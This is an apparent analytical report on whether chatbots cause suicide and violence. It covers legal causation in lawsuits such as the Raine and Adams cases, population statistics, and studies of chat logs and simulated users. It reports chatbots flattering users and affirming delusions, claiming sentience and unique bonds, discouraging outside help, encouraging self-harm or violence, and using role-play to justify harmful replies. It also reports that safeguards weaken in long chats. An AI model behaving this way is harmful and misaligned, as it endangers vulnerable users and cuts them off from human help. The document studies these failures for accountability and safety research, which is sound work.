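| Replies | Advice not to leave a sign for his family | More than 100 directions to seek help | How often, in the full chats, ChatGPT discouraged him from telling someone |
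| Change in Adam | Heavier use; nobody else knew of his attempts | Suicidal thoughts since about 11; medication | Whether he acted on ChatGPT's advice, and when his decline and any change in medication began |
| Death | Reply to his last photograph; planned date in August | Earlier attempts; information from other sources | Whether a safer response that night would have stopped him or brought help in time |

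Company records could settle the first row, and the full chats could largely settle the second. For the third, lawyers would also need medical records and testimony from people who knew Adam. Experts might carry out a psychological autopsy, reconstructing his state of mind from records and interviews. The fourth is the hardest to settle because it depends on something that didn't happen. The family's best answer is an alert to his parents, who were in the same house and so would not have had to rely on Adam to seek help.

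### When the victim is someone else

If a user kills another person, the family also has to prove that the user's state of mind led to a decision to harm someone who never used the chatbot. The company can argue that the crime was a superseding cause and that it owed the victim no duty.

These arguments don't always succeed. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a California radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers racing to find him forced a car off the road, killing its driver. The California Supreme Court held the station liable because reckless driving was a predictable result of the contest. OpenAI would answer that ChatGPT never invited anyone to commit a crime.

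Suzanne Adams's estate has fairly strong evidence that ChatGPT helped convince her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, that she was his enemy. The link between that belief and the killing is weak, because his public chats contain no discussion of killing her. The estate needs the missing logs, or an expert who can persuade a jury that violence was a predictable result of what he believed.

Soelberg's illness helps each side on a different question. The more unstable he was before he used ChatGPT, the easier it is for OpenAI to argue that he might have killed his mother anyway. But a killing driven by delusions is less of a free choice, so it is harder to argue that his decision broke the causal link between ChatGPT and her death.

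The woman suing in federal court over the Florida State University shooting alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack, according to Law360. If the chats contain only factual answers, her case on causation is weak, because the gunman could probably have found the same facts elsewhere. Her case would be better if she could show that the replies strengthened his wish to attack, or that the messages together revealed a plan. Even then, she would have to show that a warning would have reached someone able to stop him.

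### What chat logs add, and what they can't show

Lawyers in suicide cases usually have to rely on notes and witnesses' memories to reconstruct what influenced the person. In *Carter*, prosecutors had no recording of the decisive phone call and relied on what Carter later told a friend about it. A full chat log removes this uncertainty about what was said.

A log can also show that a chatbot's replies were addressed to one person. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), parents blamed Ozzy Osbourne's songs for the suicide of their 19-year-old son. A California appeals court rejected the claim, partly because a recorded song doesn't urge a particular listener to act in real time. ChatGPT answered Adam directly, using what he had just told it, so OpenAI can't easily compare its replies to a song.

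Even a full chat log can't show what the person would have done without the chatbot. Experts could send Adam's messages to a version of ChatGPT with stricter instructions and show the jury its replies, but they would have to guess how he would have answered.

Comparing different nights in the same chat log can only partly establish causation. On the March night when Adam said he would kill himself, ChatGPT suggested that he seek help, and he survived. He died in April after it assessed his preparations. This difference fits his parents' argument, but he had made several attempts in between and may have been far more determined by April.

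## Do chatbots raise the risk of suicide or violence across a population?

A chat log can show what ChatGPT told Adam Raine, but not whether using chatbots makes people more likely to kill themselves. This is a question of general causation, and answering it requires data on large groups of people, including the many who came to no harm.

Chatbots could push some users towards suicide and keep others from it. They would then cause some deaths even if the total stayed the same or fell. A family in court has to show that chatbots can cause a suicide and that one contributed to this particular death, but not that chatbots raise the total. A health ministry would also want to know how chatbots affect the total number of suicides.

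### How many users would die anyway

WHO's *Suicide worldwide in 2021* estimates that about 727,000 people died by suicide that year. The age-adjusted global rate was 8.9 per 100,000 people, down from 9.0 in 2019, according to IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025). WHO (2026) has since released estimates through 2023, but a small change in the rate would not affect the argument here.

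OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. At the 2021 global suicide rate, about 107,000 of them would kill themselves in a year, or roughly 2,000 a week, even if ChatGPT had no effect on any of them. This figure is rough because ChatGPT's users are not representative of the world's population. Few are small children, who rarely die by suicide, and people in distress may be more likely than others to use a chatbot. Still, the true number is very probably at least in the tens of thousands a year.

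Even if ChatGPT were harmless, thousands of people would use it each month before dying by suicide, so its use alone is weak evidence that it played a part in a death. The content of the conversation can be much better evidence.

The same arithmetic shows how much harm or good could go unnoticed. If ChatGPT raised its users' risk by 1%, it would cause about 1,070 extra deaths a year, far more than all the publicly known cases. A 1% reduction would prevent as many deaths, but no one could identify the people saved.

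National statistics are too coarse to detect an effect of this size. In the United States, suicides peaked in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and fell through 2024, according to KFF's *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026). Provisional figures show that they then rose by nearly 250, or about half of one percent, in 2025. Many other things changed over those years, so these figures don't show whether chatbots raise or lower the risk of suicide.

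The average effect of chatbot use on suicide risk is also a poor guide to whether it caused a particular death. If chatbot use raised the risk by 1%, about one in 101 suicides among users would be due to it. If it doubled the risk, the share would be half, which is roughly the threshold for saying that it "more likely than not" caused a given user's suicide. But users whom a chatbot talked out of seeking help are a much smaller group, and their risk may be far above the average for all users.

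### What OpenAI's estimates measure

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated what percentage of its users showed signs of a crisis in a given week. The percentages below come from its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The head counts are based on 800 million weekly users, a figure OpenAI's chief executive had recently given, according to Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis*.

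| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (also counts suicidal thoughts and implicit signs) |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each problem looks like in a conversation, had outside clinicians review its definitions, and searched real conversations for matches. The company says it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. It calls the figures initial and warns that they may change materially as its methods improve. Some users show more than one sign, so the rows can't be added together.

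The figures could be too low or too high. The user count for suicide includes only people who gave explicit signs of planning or intent, so it might miss someone who wrote about "coming home", as Sewell Setzer did. But alerts often turn out not to be emergencies. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, a pilot study of a much smaller product, 8% of participants set off an automated safety alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours, and none met their criteria for contacting the person.

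Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 would not give a reliable yearly figure, because the same person may be counted in more than one week. The number of people who discuss suicidal plans with ChatGPT in a year could be a little over 1.2 million or many times that.

Most people in OpenAI's count will not die by suicide. At the global rate, about 1,400 out of 800 million people would die by suicide in an average week. Even if all 1,400 had been in OpenAI's count that week, the count would have included more than 800 people for each death. Clinicians face a similar problem with patients they know far better. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four will die by suicide over the next couple of years.

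The estimates show how many people in trouble talk to ChatGPT, and so how much its replies could matter, but they can't show whether it makes things worse. OpenAI would find conversations like these whether ChatGPT was causing crises, relieving them or having no effect on them. In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that an updated model gave fewer undesirable replies, but that finding doesn't measure what users did afterwards.

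### What psychiatric records show

Hospital records come closer to measuring harm, since clinicians see what happens to patients outside the chat. In *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2025) searched more than 10 million clinical notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 likely misspellings. The notes came from the records of 53,974 people who had contact with psychiatric services in one Danish region between September 2022 and June 2025.

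The search turned up 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read the notes separately, settled their disagreements, and judged that 38 patients' notes were compatible with harm from a chatbot. The largest groups were 11 patients with delusions, six with suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five with eating disorders. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, such as learning about their illness or easing loneliness.

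The 38 cases of possible harm among 54,000 psychiatric patients are not a reliable measure of how often chatbots harm such patients. Staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, so the researchers could find only patients whose chatbot use came up and whose clinicians recorded it. Comparing the 38 with the 32 patients possibly helped is also unreliable, because a doctor has more reason to record a chatbot that feeds a delusion than one that cheers a patient up. The definition of possible harm was broad enough to include asking a chatbot about suicide methods, which a patient might otherwise have looked up elsewhere.

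Such notes became more common over time. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who led the research, attributes part of the increase to greater awareness among staff. He believes the cases are "only the tip of the iceberg", according to Aarhus University's *New research*. He is probably right that many cases go unrecorded, but many benefits must also go unrecorded.

Olsen and his co-authors say that the notes are not evidence of a causal effect, since nobody knows how the patients would have fared without a chatbot. Others can drop this caution when they repeat the result. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, describes "a study of 54,000 Danish mental health patients" and says that chatbot use has "directly led to" worsening illness and suicides. The researchers did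 search the records of 54,000 patients, but only 126 of those records mentioned a chatbot.

Case reports from clinicians are more detailed, but they have no comparison group. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a report on one patient, the psychiatrists considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors, not the main cause, and said that only long-term studies of whole populations could show how common such harm is. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, also concludes that existing reports can suggest how a chatbot might reinforce a delusion but can't establish that it causes or worsens psychosis.

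Different reviews may cover the same patients. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* lists 36 cases that Chung and colleagues collected from the news as one of its own "cases", so the same widely reported deaths can reappear in the medical literature and look like new evidence.

### Trials of therapy chatbots

Random assignment provides the missing comparison, because chance decides who gets the chatbot. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) describes a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by researchers at Dartmouth College. Of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, 106 were randomly assigned to use Therabot and 104 to a waiting list.

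The Therabot group used the chatbot for an average of about six hours over four weeks. Their symptoms fell more than those of people on the waiting list, both at four weeks and at eight. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) gives average reductions of 51% for symptoms of depression and 31% for anxiety. Those figures measure change from the start of the trial, so they include any improvement that would have happened anyway. A waiting list is also a weak comparison, because people on it get no attention and know they are missing out.

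This is good evidence that a chatbot can relieve distress, and it counts against the view that chatbots are simply harmful. But staff monitored Therabot throughout the trial. They had to step in 15 times over safety concerns, including suicidal thoughts, and corrected inappropriate replies 13 times. Michael Heinz, the study's first author, said no generative AI was ready to work on its own in mental health. The trial therefore tested a purpose-built chatbot together with staff supervision, and Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer had neither.

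*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) bears more directly on ordinary chatbots. The trial randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or assessment alone. This design can separate the benefit of a therapeutic chatbot from the benefit of having any chatbot to talk to. But the trial measured depression, anxiety and well-being, and a chatbot might improve all three on average while still giving a disastrous reply to one person in ten thousand.

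Trials of this size can't measure deaths. A year-long trial of people at average risk would need about 260,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the suicide rate, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. To detect a 10% increase, it would need more than 18 million in each group. Recruiting only people at high risk would reduce these numbers, but it would be hard to justify assigning suicidal people to use a product that might harm them.

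### Why heavy use and distress go together

Studies of heavy chatbot use mostly measure loneliness and well-being, which are easier to study than suicide because problems with them are more common. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two kinds of voice chat, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice.

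People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the study lonelier, saw less of other people and were more dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. The researchers randomly assigned how participants talked to ChatGPT and what about, but participants chose how long to talk, so those who talked longest may have fared worse that month anyway. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole group, but the study had no group without a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't rule out other causes, such as the holidays.

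The study also provides little evidence about the kind of use in the fatal cases. Its participants spent about five minutes a day on ChatGPT, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes. Adam Raine was spending nearly four hours a day on it by March 2025.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, followed people for longer, surveying 1,182 Character.AI users and then 439 of them again about a year later. How intensively people used the chatbots at the start had no significant direct link with their later well-being. There was a small indirect link, because heavier users tended to remain heavier users, and heavy users at follow-up reported lower well-being. Those heavy users also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for much of the difference in well-being.

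Zhang and her co-authors read this as a sign that chatbots displace human company. They may be right, but they measured later chatbot use, time with other people and later well-being in the same follow-up survey, so they can't tell which changed first. Someone who loses a friend may see fewer people, feel worse and turn to a chatbot for company. Nearly two thirds of the original group also did not complete the follow-up survey, and those doing worst may have been the least likely to reply.

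Distressed people seek out chatbots. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites surveys in which roughly a quarter to a half of respondents used chatbots for mental health. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* cites data suggesting that nearly half of users with mental health conditions turn to chatbots for psychological support. So heavy users would include many unhappy people even if chatbots had no effect on them.

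A third factor can also produce the whole pattern by itself. In an invented group of 10,000 people, 1,000 have stopped sleeping properly. Half of these bad sleepers use a chatbot heavily, because they are awake at night, compared with a tenth of the others. Suicidal thoughts affect 20% of the bad sleepers and 2% of the others, and the chatbot has no effect on anyone. Yet 118 of the 1,400 heavy users (8.4%) have suicidal thoughts, compared with 262 of the remaining 8,600 people (3%), so heavy users are nearly three times as likely to have them.

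Researchers who had asked about sleep could compare bad sleepers only with other bad sleepers, and the gap would disappear. They can't adjust for a factor they didn't measure, and the onset of a psychiatric illness is hard to measure from outside.

Heavy use could still be harmful. A lonely person can use a chatbot more and then grow lonelier because of it. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people as changes that may come before a more serious breakdown. These changes could be useful warning signs whether or not the chatbot causes them.

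### When users say a chatbot saved them

Some evidence of benefit comes from users. Fang and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that chatbots can help prevent suicide. In one of the documented cases, Jaswant Singh Chail said that remembering his Replika companion's words made him abandon his attack.

A user who says a chatbot stopped a suicide attempt knows how close the attempt was, which no relative or researcher can know. But, like the Belgian widow, the user can't know what would have happened without the chatbot. Surveys of an app's current users are also biased in the app's favor, because they include people who believe the app saved them but miss any deaths it contributed to.

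These accounts still matter because even a rare benefit could be large in total. If ChatGPT prevented the deaths of one in a thousand of the 1.2 million people in OpenAI's weekly estimate, it would have saved about 1,200 lives. The available studies can't rule out that it saved that many people or that it led to as many additional deaths.

### Studies that could settle it

A case-crossover study compares each person with themselves at another time. For people who had died by suicide or attempted it, researchers would compare chatbot use on the last day before the death or attempt with use on, say, the same weekday a month earlier. Things that don't change from month to month, such as a person's childhood or a long-standing diagnosis, then can't distort the result.

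Suppose 60 people had a long session only on the last day, and 30 had one only on the earlier day. People who did the same on both days don't affect the estimate. The ratio of 60 to 30 would suggest that the odds of suicide are about twice as high after a long session. This estimate could be misleading because a crisis can develop within a month and increase both chatbot use and the risk of death, as may have happened with Adam Raine. It would be better to compare what the chatbot wrote on the two days, or to study days when an outage kept people off it, since users don't choose when outages happen.

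Researchers could also study the effects of product changes, especially those that reach some users before others. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025 but soon restored GPT-4o for paying users, who kept it until February 2026. If GPT-4o was more dangerous than GPT-5, suicide attempts should have fallen among the free users who lost it, relative to the trend among paying users. Researchers would first have to check that the two groups had similar trends before August.

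This comparison could mislead because the customers who returned to GPT-4o may have been the ones most attached to it. Losing a familiar chatbot may also be dangerous in itself, as Joe Ceccanti's case and Replika's 2023 changes both suggest. Even with ten million people in each group, an effect could be hard to detect. At the global rate, about 445 people in each group would die by suicide in six months. A 10% effect would mean a difference of about 45 deaths, and chance alone could easily produce a difference of 30. Researchers would do better to count suicide attempts, which are much more common than deaths, if hospitals record them reliably.

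Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for under-18s offers a similar opportunity. In November 2025, 17-year-olds lost access to the chats while 18-year-olds kept it, and the two groups are otherwise much alike. Poor age checks would make the comparison less reliable, because some 17-year-olds would have kept using the chats.

The most complete evidence would come from linking chatbot accounts to death records. An independent body could match the two without telling the company who had died or giving researchers anyone's name. Researchers could then compare suicide rates among users who received different replies to similar messages, and count deaths in which the family never found a chat. Denmark would be a good place to start because its residents have a personal number that appears in both health and death records. ChatGPT accounts don't include that number, so matching would have to rely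 on details like name and date of birth, and people would have good reason to worry about who else might get the linked data.

Linked records would also allow a randomized trial, the fairest kind of test. A company introducing a new safeguard could give it to a random half of users a month early and later compare hospital admissions and deaths in the two halves. Nobody would receive anything worse than the existing product, and each group could include hundreds of millions of people.

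### Is there comparable evidence about violence?

There is much less evidence about violence. Patel and Hussain (2024), in *Do AI Chatbots Incite Harmful Behaviours in Mental Health Patients?*, noted that little had been written about people using chatbots to commit crimes, particularly people with a mental illness. None of the studies described above set out to measure violence. The Danish researchers sorted their 38 patients by symptom, and OpenAI's October 2025 estimates covered suicide, psychosis and emotional attachment but not plans to hurt other people.

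The studies of delusions provide only indirect evidence about violence. If chatbots make psychosis worse, they might lead to a few more killings like those of Suzanne Adams and Margaux Whittemore. But most people with psychosis never attack anyone, so even a substantial effect on delusions could have a very small effect on violence. The findings on loneliness are even less direct evidence, since most lonely people are no danger to others.

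Mass attacks are so rare that even a large change in their number would be hard to detect in official statistics. In a country that averages 20 a year, chance alone would put the yearly total at least five above or below that average in about one year out of three. If chatbots caused five more attacks every year, it could take many years to notice. Counting deaths would be even less reliable, because one attacker may kill nobody and another may kill eight people, as the attacker in Tumbler Ridge did.

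Researchers could learn more by starting with ordinary assaults and threats, which are common enough to count, and comparing a person's chats before an offence with the same person's chats from weeks without one. Courts already hold some chat logs, as in the prosecution of Phoenix Ikner. But police are most likely to look for chats when they suspect planning, so a study based only on court files would overstate the link between chatbots and violence.

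## Which chatbot behaviours recur in the records?

Chat logs record what chatbots wrote to people who came to harm, although population data can't yet show whether chatbots raise the risk of suicide or violence. Similar replies in the logs of people who never met would be evidence that the replies result from how chatbots work rather than from one user's habits.

### What 19 people's chat logs contain

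The most detailed evidence comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), which covers the logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm from a chatbot, by their own account or their family's. Many came through the Human Line Project, a support group. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. One of the 19 people died by suicide.

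The researchers, who included a psychiatrist, read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for things a user or chatbot does in a single message, such as expressing suicidal thoughts or claiming to have feelings. There were too many messages to label by hand, so Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored how well each code fitted each message, from 0 to 10, using the three messages before it as context. The researchers counted most codes as present at a score of seven or more, but required at least nine for codes about harm.

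The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages. They told users that the users or their ideas had grand significance in 37.5%, and restated what the user had just said in 36.3%. Moore and colleagues group six such behaviours as sycophancy. The introduction to their preprint gives the share of chatbot messages showing sycophancy as more than 80%, but their results and later summary both give more than 70%, which is the safer figure.

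After a user or chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations continued for more than twice as long as they did after other messages at a similar point. After a chatbot claimed to be sentient, they continued for more than 50% longer. Romance may keep people talking, or the most attached users may talk longest and express romantic interest most often. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within three messages and 3.9 times as likely to present itself as sentient.

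Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot acknowledged their feelings in 66.2% of these cases, but discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in only 56.4%. In 9.9%, or about seven cases, it encouraged or facilitated self-harm.

The replies to violent thoughts were worse. Users expressed such thoughts in 82 messages, and the chatbot discouraged violence in 16.7% of these cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 33.3%. One sentence in the preprint gives 17% for encouragement, probably because the figure for discouragement was misplaced, but the summary that Moore and colleagues published with the final citation gives 33.3%. In one exchange, a user wanted to kill employees of an AI company that he believed had killed his chatbot girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and take revenge afterwards. Futurism reported that Moore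 called such exchanges "edge cases" within the group, but also "obviously concerning".

*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* tested four language models on 2,160 invented scenarios and found the same gap between suicide and violence. Excluding neutral replies, 54.7% of replies in homicide scenarios made matters worse, compared with 34.1% in suicide scenarios. Developers may have worked more on how models respond to suicide risk, for which there is an established script and a hotline to recommend.

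### How far to trust the counts

Moore and colleagues checked Gemini's labels against their own on 560 messages. Agreement was moderate (kappa 0.566), only slightly lower than the agreement among the human readers (0.613). Gemini mostly erred by applying codes too often. In the half of the sample drawn at random, it applied a code 49 times, while most of the human readers agreed with only 19 of those labels and would have applied a code 25 times in all. Some of the published rates may therefore be about twice what a careful human reader would find.

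Agreement also varied greatly from code to code, and was close to chance for whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities. The counts of suicidal and violent messages are more reliable, because two researchers reread every message Gemini had flagged and rejected 12 of the 81 flagged as suicidal and 51 of the 133 flagged as violent. But they didn't do the same for the chatbots' replies, so the 9.9% and 33.3% figures still depend on Gemini's classifications.

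The sample is a bigger limitation. Participants or their families volunteered because something had gone wrong, and the researchers left out logs that showed no delusions. The high rates of delusional talk are partly a result of this selection. Two of the 19 users account for nearly half of all the messages. Where the model is known, 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o, so the study provides little evidence about other chatbots. Some participants had also appeared in prominent news stories, so the logs and the press cases are not fully independent evidence.

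### The excerpts in the Raine and Shamblin complaints

Roine and colleagues read a small number of exchanges closely, as literary scholars would read a story. They compare ChatGPT to an improvising actor, who accepts whatever a partner offers and adds to it. Actors also create tension by resisting, but the chatbot keeps agreeing. The researchers call this "affirmative narration".

In the excerpts from the Raine, Shamblin and Enneking complaints, ChatGPT kept assuring the user that it was present and listening. It also made other people seem less important, for example by telling Zane Shamblin that he didn't have to reply to his parents' messages. Adam Raine's chats show the same closeness to ChatGPT and distance from family, which Roine and her co-authors liken to grooming.

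Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter who is suing OpenAI, came to believe that he had made a mathematical breakthrough. Each time he asked for a reality check, ChatGPT supplied a new storyline. First it cast him as a lone inventor like Leonardo da Vinci, then as the only person who could warn the world about broken encryption, and finally as a target of government surveillance. Similarly, when Michael Lines worried that he was deluded, ChatGPT told him that prophets had doubted too. In both cases, ChatGPT made the user's doubt, which might have ended the delusion, part of the story. Brooks stopped believing in his discovery after he described it to Gemini, which had none of the earlier conversation in its context window and told him that it was probably false.

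A close reading shows how an exchange works but not how common it is. The lawyers chose these excerpts, and two groups of them prepared all the complaints filed that November, so some of the repeated phrases may reflect what the lawyers were looking for. The comparison with grooming fits the effect on the user better than the cause, since a groomer has a purpose. Transcripts also can't establish the further claim by Roine and her colleagues that chatbots learned to use such plots to keep people engaged.

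### Companion chatbots and simulated users

Researchers can put the same situation to several chatbots in a test, which they can't do with real logs. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes 960 simulated conversations of 20 turns each, run by a team mostly from Singapore's media and technology regulator. A language model played two versions of each of six invented people, who ranged from teenagers to an elderly widow. One version was having suicidal thoughts and the other was planning to act on them, which are two of the five stages of crisis in the team's framework.

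The chatbots tested were Replika, three Character.AI characters and four general-purpose assistants, all used through the public apps. A second model, GPT-5.4, checked each reply for nine harmful behaviours and seven protective ones. The harmful ones included glorifying suicide, validating hopeless beliefs and discouraging contact with other people.

| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more harmful flags |
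|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The bully is a deliberately hostile character, so its bad score isn't surprising. The friend and the therapist scored about as badly, which is more worrying because a lonely person might well choose one of them.

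Chatbots sometimes recognised a crisis and still replied harmfully. Grok recognised the risk in 85% of its conversations and still gave harmful replies in most of them. According to the Raine complaint, ChatGPT told Adam in March that he was describing suicidal ideation, but its worst replies came later. A test that measures only whether a chatbot detects danger would miss this problem.

The chatbots also diverged when the simulated person moved from suicidal thoughts to a plan. GPT-5.5's rate on the table's measure fell from 23.3% to 10.0%, while Grok's rose from 65% to 100%. At the planning stage, 170 of the 240 conversations with companion apps contained at least one reply that glorified suicide, moved the person closer to acting or gave information about methods. In one example, an app missed the crisis, reinforced the person's sense of being ready and offered no referral.

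General-purpose assistants may have more trouble with early signs of distress than with later ones. In the MIT simulations reported in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, GPT-5 helped in 76.4% of its replies to early, subtle distress and 93.0% of those to later, more explicit distress. Former Google employees similarly recalled that the company's chatbot handled plain statements of suicidal intent better than hints.

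Liao and colleagues asked six experts to review the definitions of the behaviours, but the experts did not check GPT-5.4's labels on the conversations. OpenAI made both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, one of the assistants being judged, which could have biased the labels in GPT-5.5's favour. The simulated users also spoke like Singaporeans, and some models may have misunderstood them. Differences as large as those between Claude and the Character.AI characters would probably remain with a better judge, but small differences in the table might not.

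### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

Twenty turns is short compared with the chats in the fatal cases, and one conversation in the study of 19 people had 5,067 messages. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". Its example is a chatbot that recommends a hotline when someone first mentions suicide but, many messages later, gives an answer that breaks its own rules.

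This is plausible because, after hundreds of messages, most of the text in the context window is the conversation itself. If the chatbot has been playing a loyal friend for weeks, it is likely to keep replying as one. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that users can also learn, over a series of sessions, how to get a model to break its rules.

The best test of this is *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), which uses 589 stretches of real conversation from 18 people in an earlier collection by many of the same researchers. The researchers gave a newer chatbot the conversation up to one of the user's messages and had it write the next reply. Then they returned to the original log and did the same at the user's next message.

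With 350 earlier messages added, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Only long conversations had that many earlier messages to add, so part of the rise may come from a different mix of users. A chatbot copying its own earlier mistakes does not fully explain the effect of length, which remained after the analysis allowed for how often the same behaviour had appeared in the chatbot's earlier replies. Each extra 100 messages still raised the rate of delusional content by about four percentage points and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about as much.

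The method can also be used to compare older and newer models. When given the same messages, GPT-4o produced the delusional content being tested for in 50.3% of scored replies and GPT-5.4 in 15.6%, a large improvement. This is a fairer comparison than one with the original logs, where the rate was 86.2%, because the researchers had picked out the worst stretches. GPT-5.4 also discouraged harm in 63.2% of the relevant replies, compared with 25.0% in the logs.

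Newer models were not better in every respect. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed a personal bond with the user about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. One version of Grok 4.20 facilitated harm in 11.6% of the relevant replies, almost the same rate as in the original logs. The test may make new models look worse than they are, because each one continues a conversation that another chatbot has already turned in a harmful direction. A safer model might have redirected the user much earlier.

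OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) also reports that an update improved safe responses in long chats by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. The company didn't publish the rates behind these percentages. A 50% improvement could mean that safe responses rose from 60% to 90%, or from 20% to 30%, and the second would still leave most responses unsafe.

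These scores may also be out of date within weeks. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested the same version of a model through the same developer connection two months apart and found its behaviour had completely reversed.

### Why failures come in clusters

Even a very reliable chatbot will probably fail in a long conversation if its mistakes are independent of one another. If each reply has a 99% chance of being safe, a conversation with 200 replies has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.99^200) of including at least one unsafe reply.

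Failures in real conversations are correlated. An unsafe reply stays in the context window and makes another one more likely. The user may return to the same subject every night, and saved memory can carry the chatbot's tone into a new chat. A filter that misses one user's way of hinting at death will probably miss it again the next day.

Liao and colleagues' results for Claude Sonnet 5 show this clustering. The model averaged 1.4 harmful flags per conversation. If the flags had fallen at random, about 75% of conversations would have had at least one and about 1% would have had five or more. In fact, 46.7% had at least one and 10.0% had five or more. Part of the clustering arises because one reply can receive several flags and because some of the invented people were harder to talk to safely.

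When unsafe replies cluster in certain conversations, fewer people receive one, but those who do may receive many. Suppose 50 users each have a conversation with 200 replies. If half the replies in one conversation are unsafe and the other 49 conversations are entirely safe, 99% of all replies are safe, but one user has received 100 unsafe ones. A company that looked only at the overall rate could easily miss that user.

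*AI Psychosis* (2026), a study of delusion-related language, describes how replies that are harmless one at a time can add up to steady reinforcement of a false belief. A chatbot could therefore leave a user worse off even if each of its 200 replies passed a check on its own.

### The behaviours that recur

Seven behaviours recur in the logs, case records or tests, but the evidence for some is much better than for others.

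| Behaviour | Researchers' logs | Complaints and other case records | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirming the user's beliefs | Very common | Soelberg, Lines, Pierre | Found in every model that Moore and colleagues replayed |
| Claiming a unique bond | Common | Raine, Shamblin | Found, at very different rates |
| Discouraging outside help | No code for it | Raine, Shamblin | Found, especially in companion apps |
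| Claiming feelings | 21.2% of chatbot messages | Chail, Setzer, Shamblin | Counted only together with similar behaviours |
| Staying in a fiction | Examples, but no count | Chail, Setzer | Examples, but no count |
| Giving dangerous information after a disclosure | A few cases, counted together with encouragement | Raine, Lacey | Found, mostly in companion apps |
| Late or formulaic referral | Often no referral; timing not counted | Shamblin, Carrier | Often no referral in companion apps; timing not counted |

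The evidence is strongest for affirmation, which appears in every kind of record and in products from several companies. Chatbots' claims to have feelings are nearly as well documented in the logs. The evidence that chatbots discourage outside help is thinner, though this behaviour may matter most, since a person who tells nobody else has only the chatbot's replies. Liao and colleagues provide some support from outside the lawsuits, finding that companion apps gave about two replies per conversation that took the place of professional care, and nearly six when the simulated person began to plan.

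Cases of a chatbot staying in a fiction are hard to count because the model may treat a real crisis as part of the story. In *DelusionEval*, Moore and colleagues could read the working notes that Qwen, a Chinese model, produced before it replied. The notes often justified a harmful reply by classing the conversation as role-play or creative writing. According to one set of notes, the model shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but within the story it was alive through the user's love.

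Companion apps rarely referred people to crisis help in the simulations, scoring 5.4% against 82.9% for general-purpose assistants. ChatGPT often referred Adam Raine to crisis help, but the problem in his case was what else it wrote. A better measure than whether a referral appeared would include how soon it came, whether it fitted what the person had just said, and whether the next reply undermined it.

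### Do the same behaviours occur in harmless chats?

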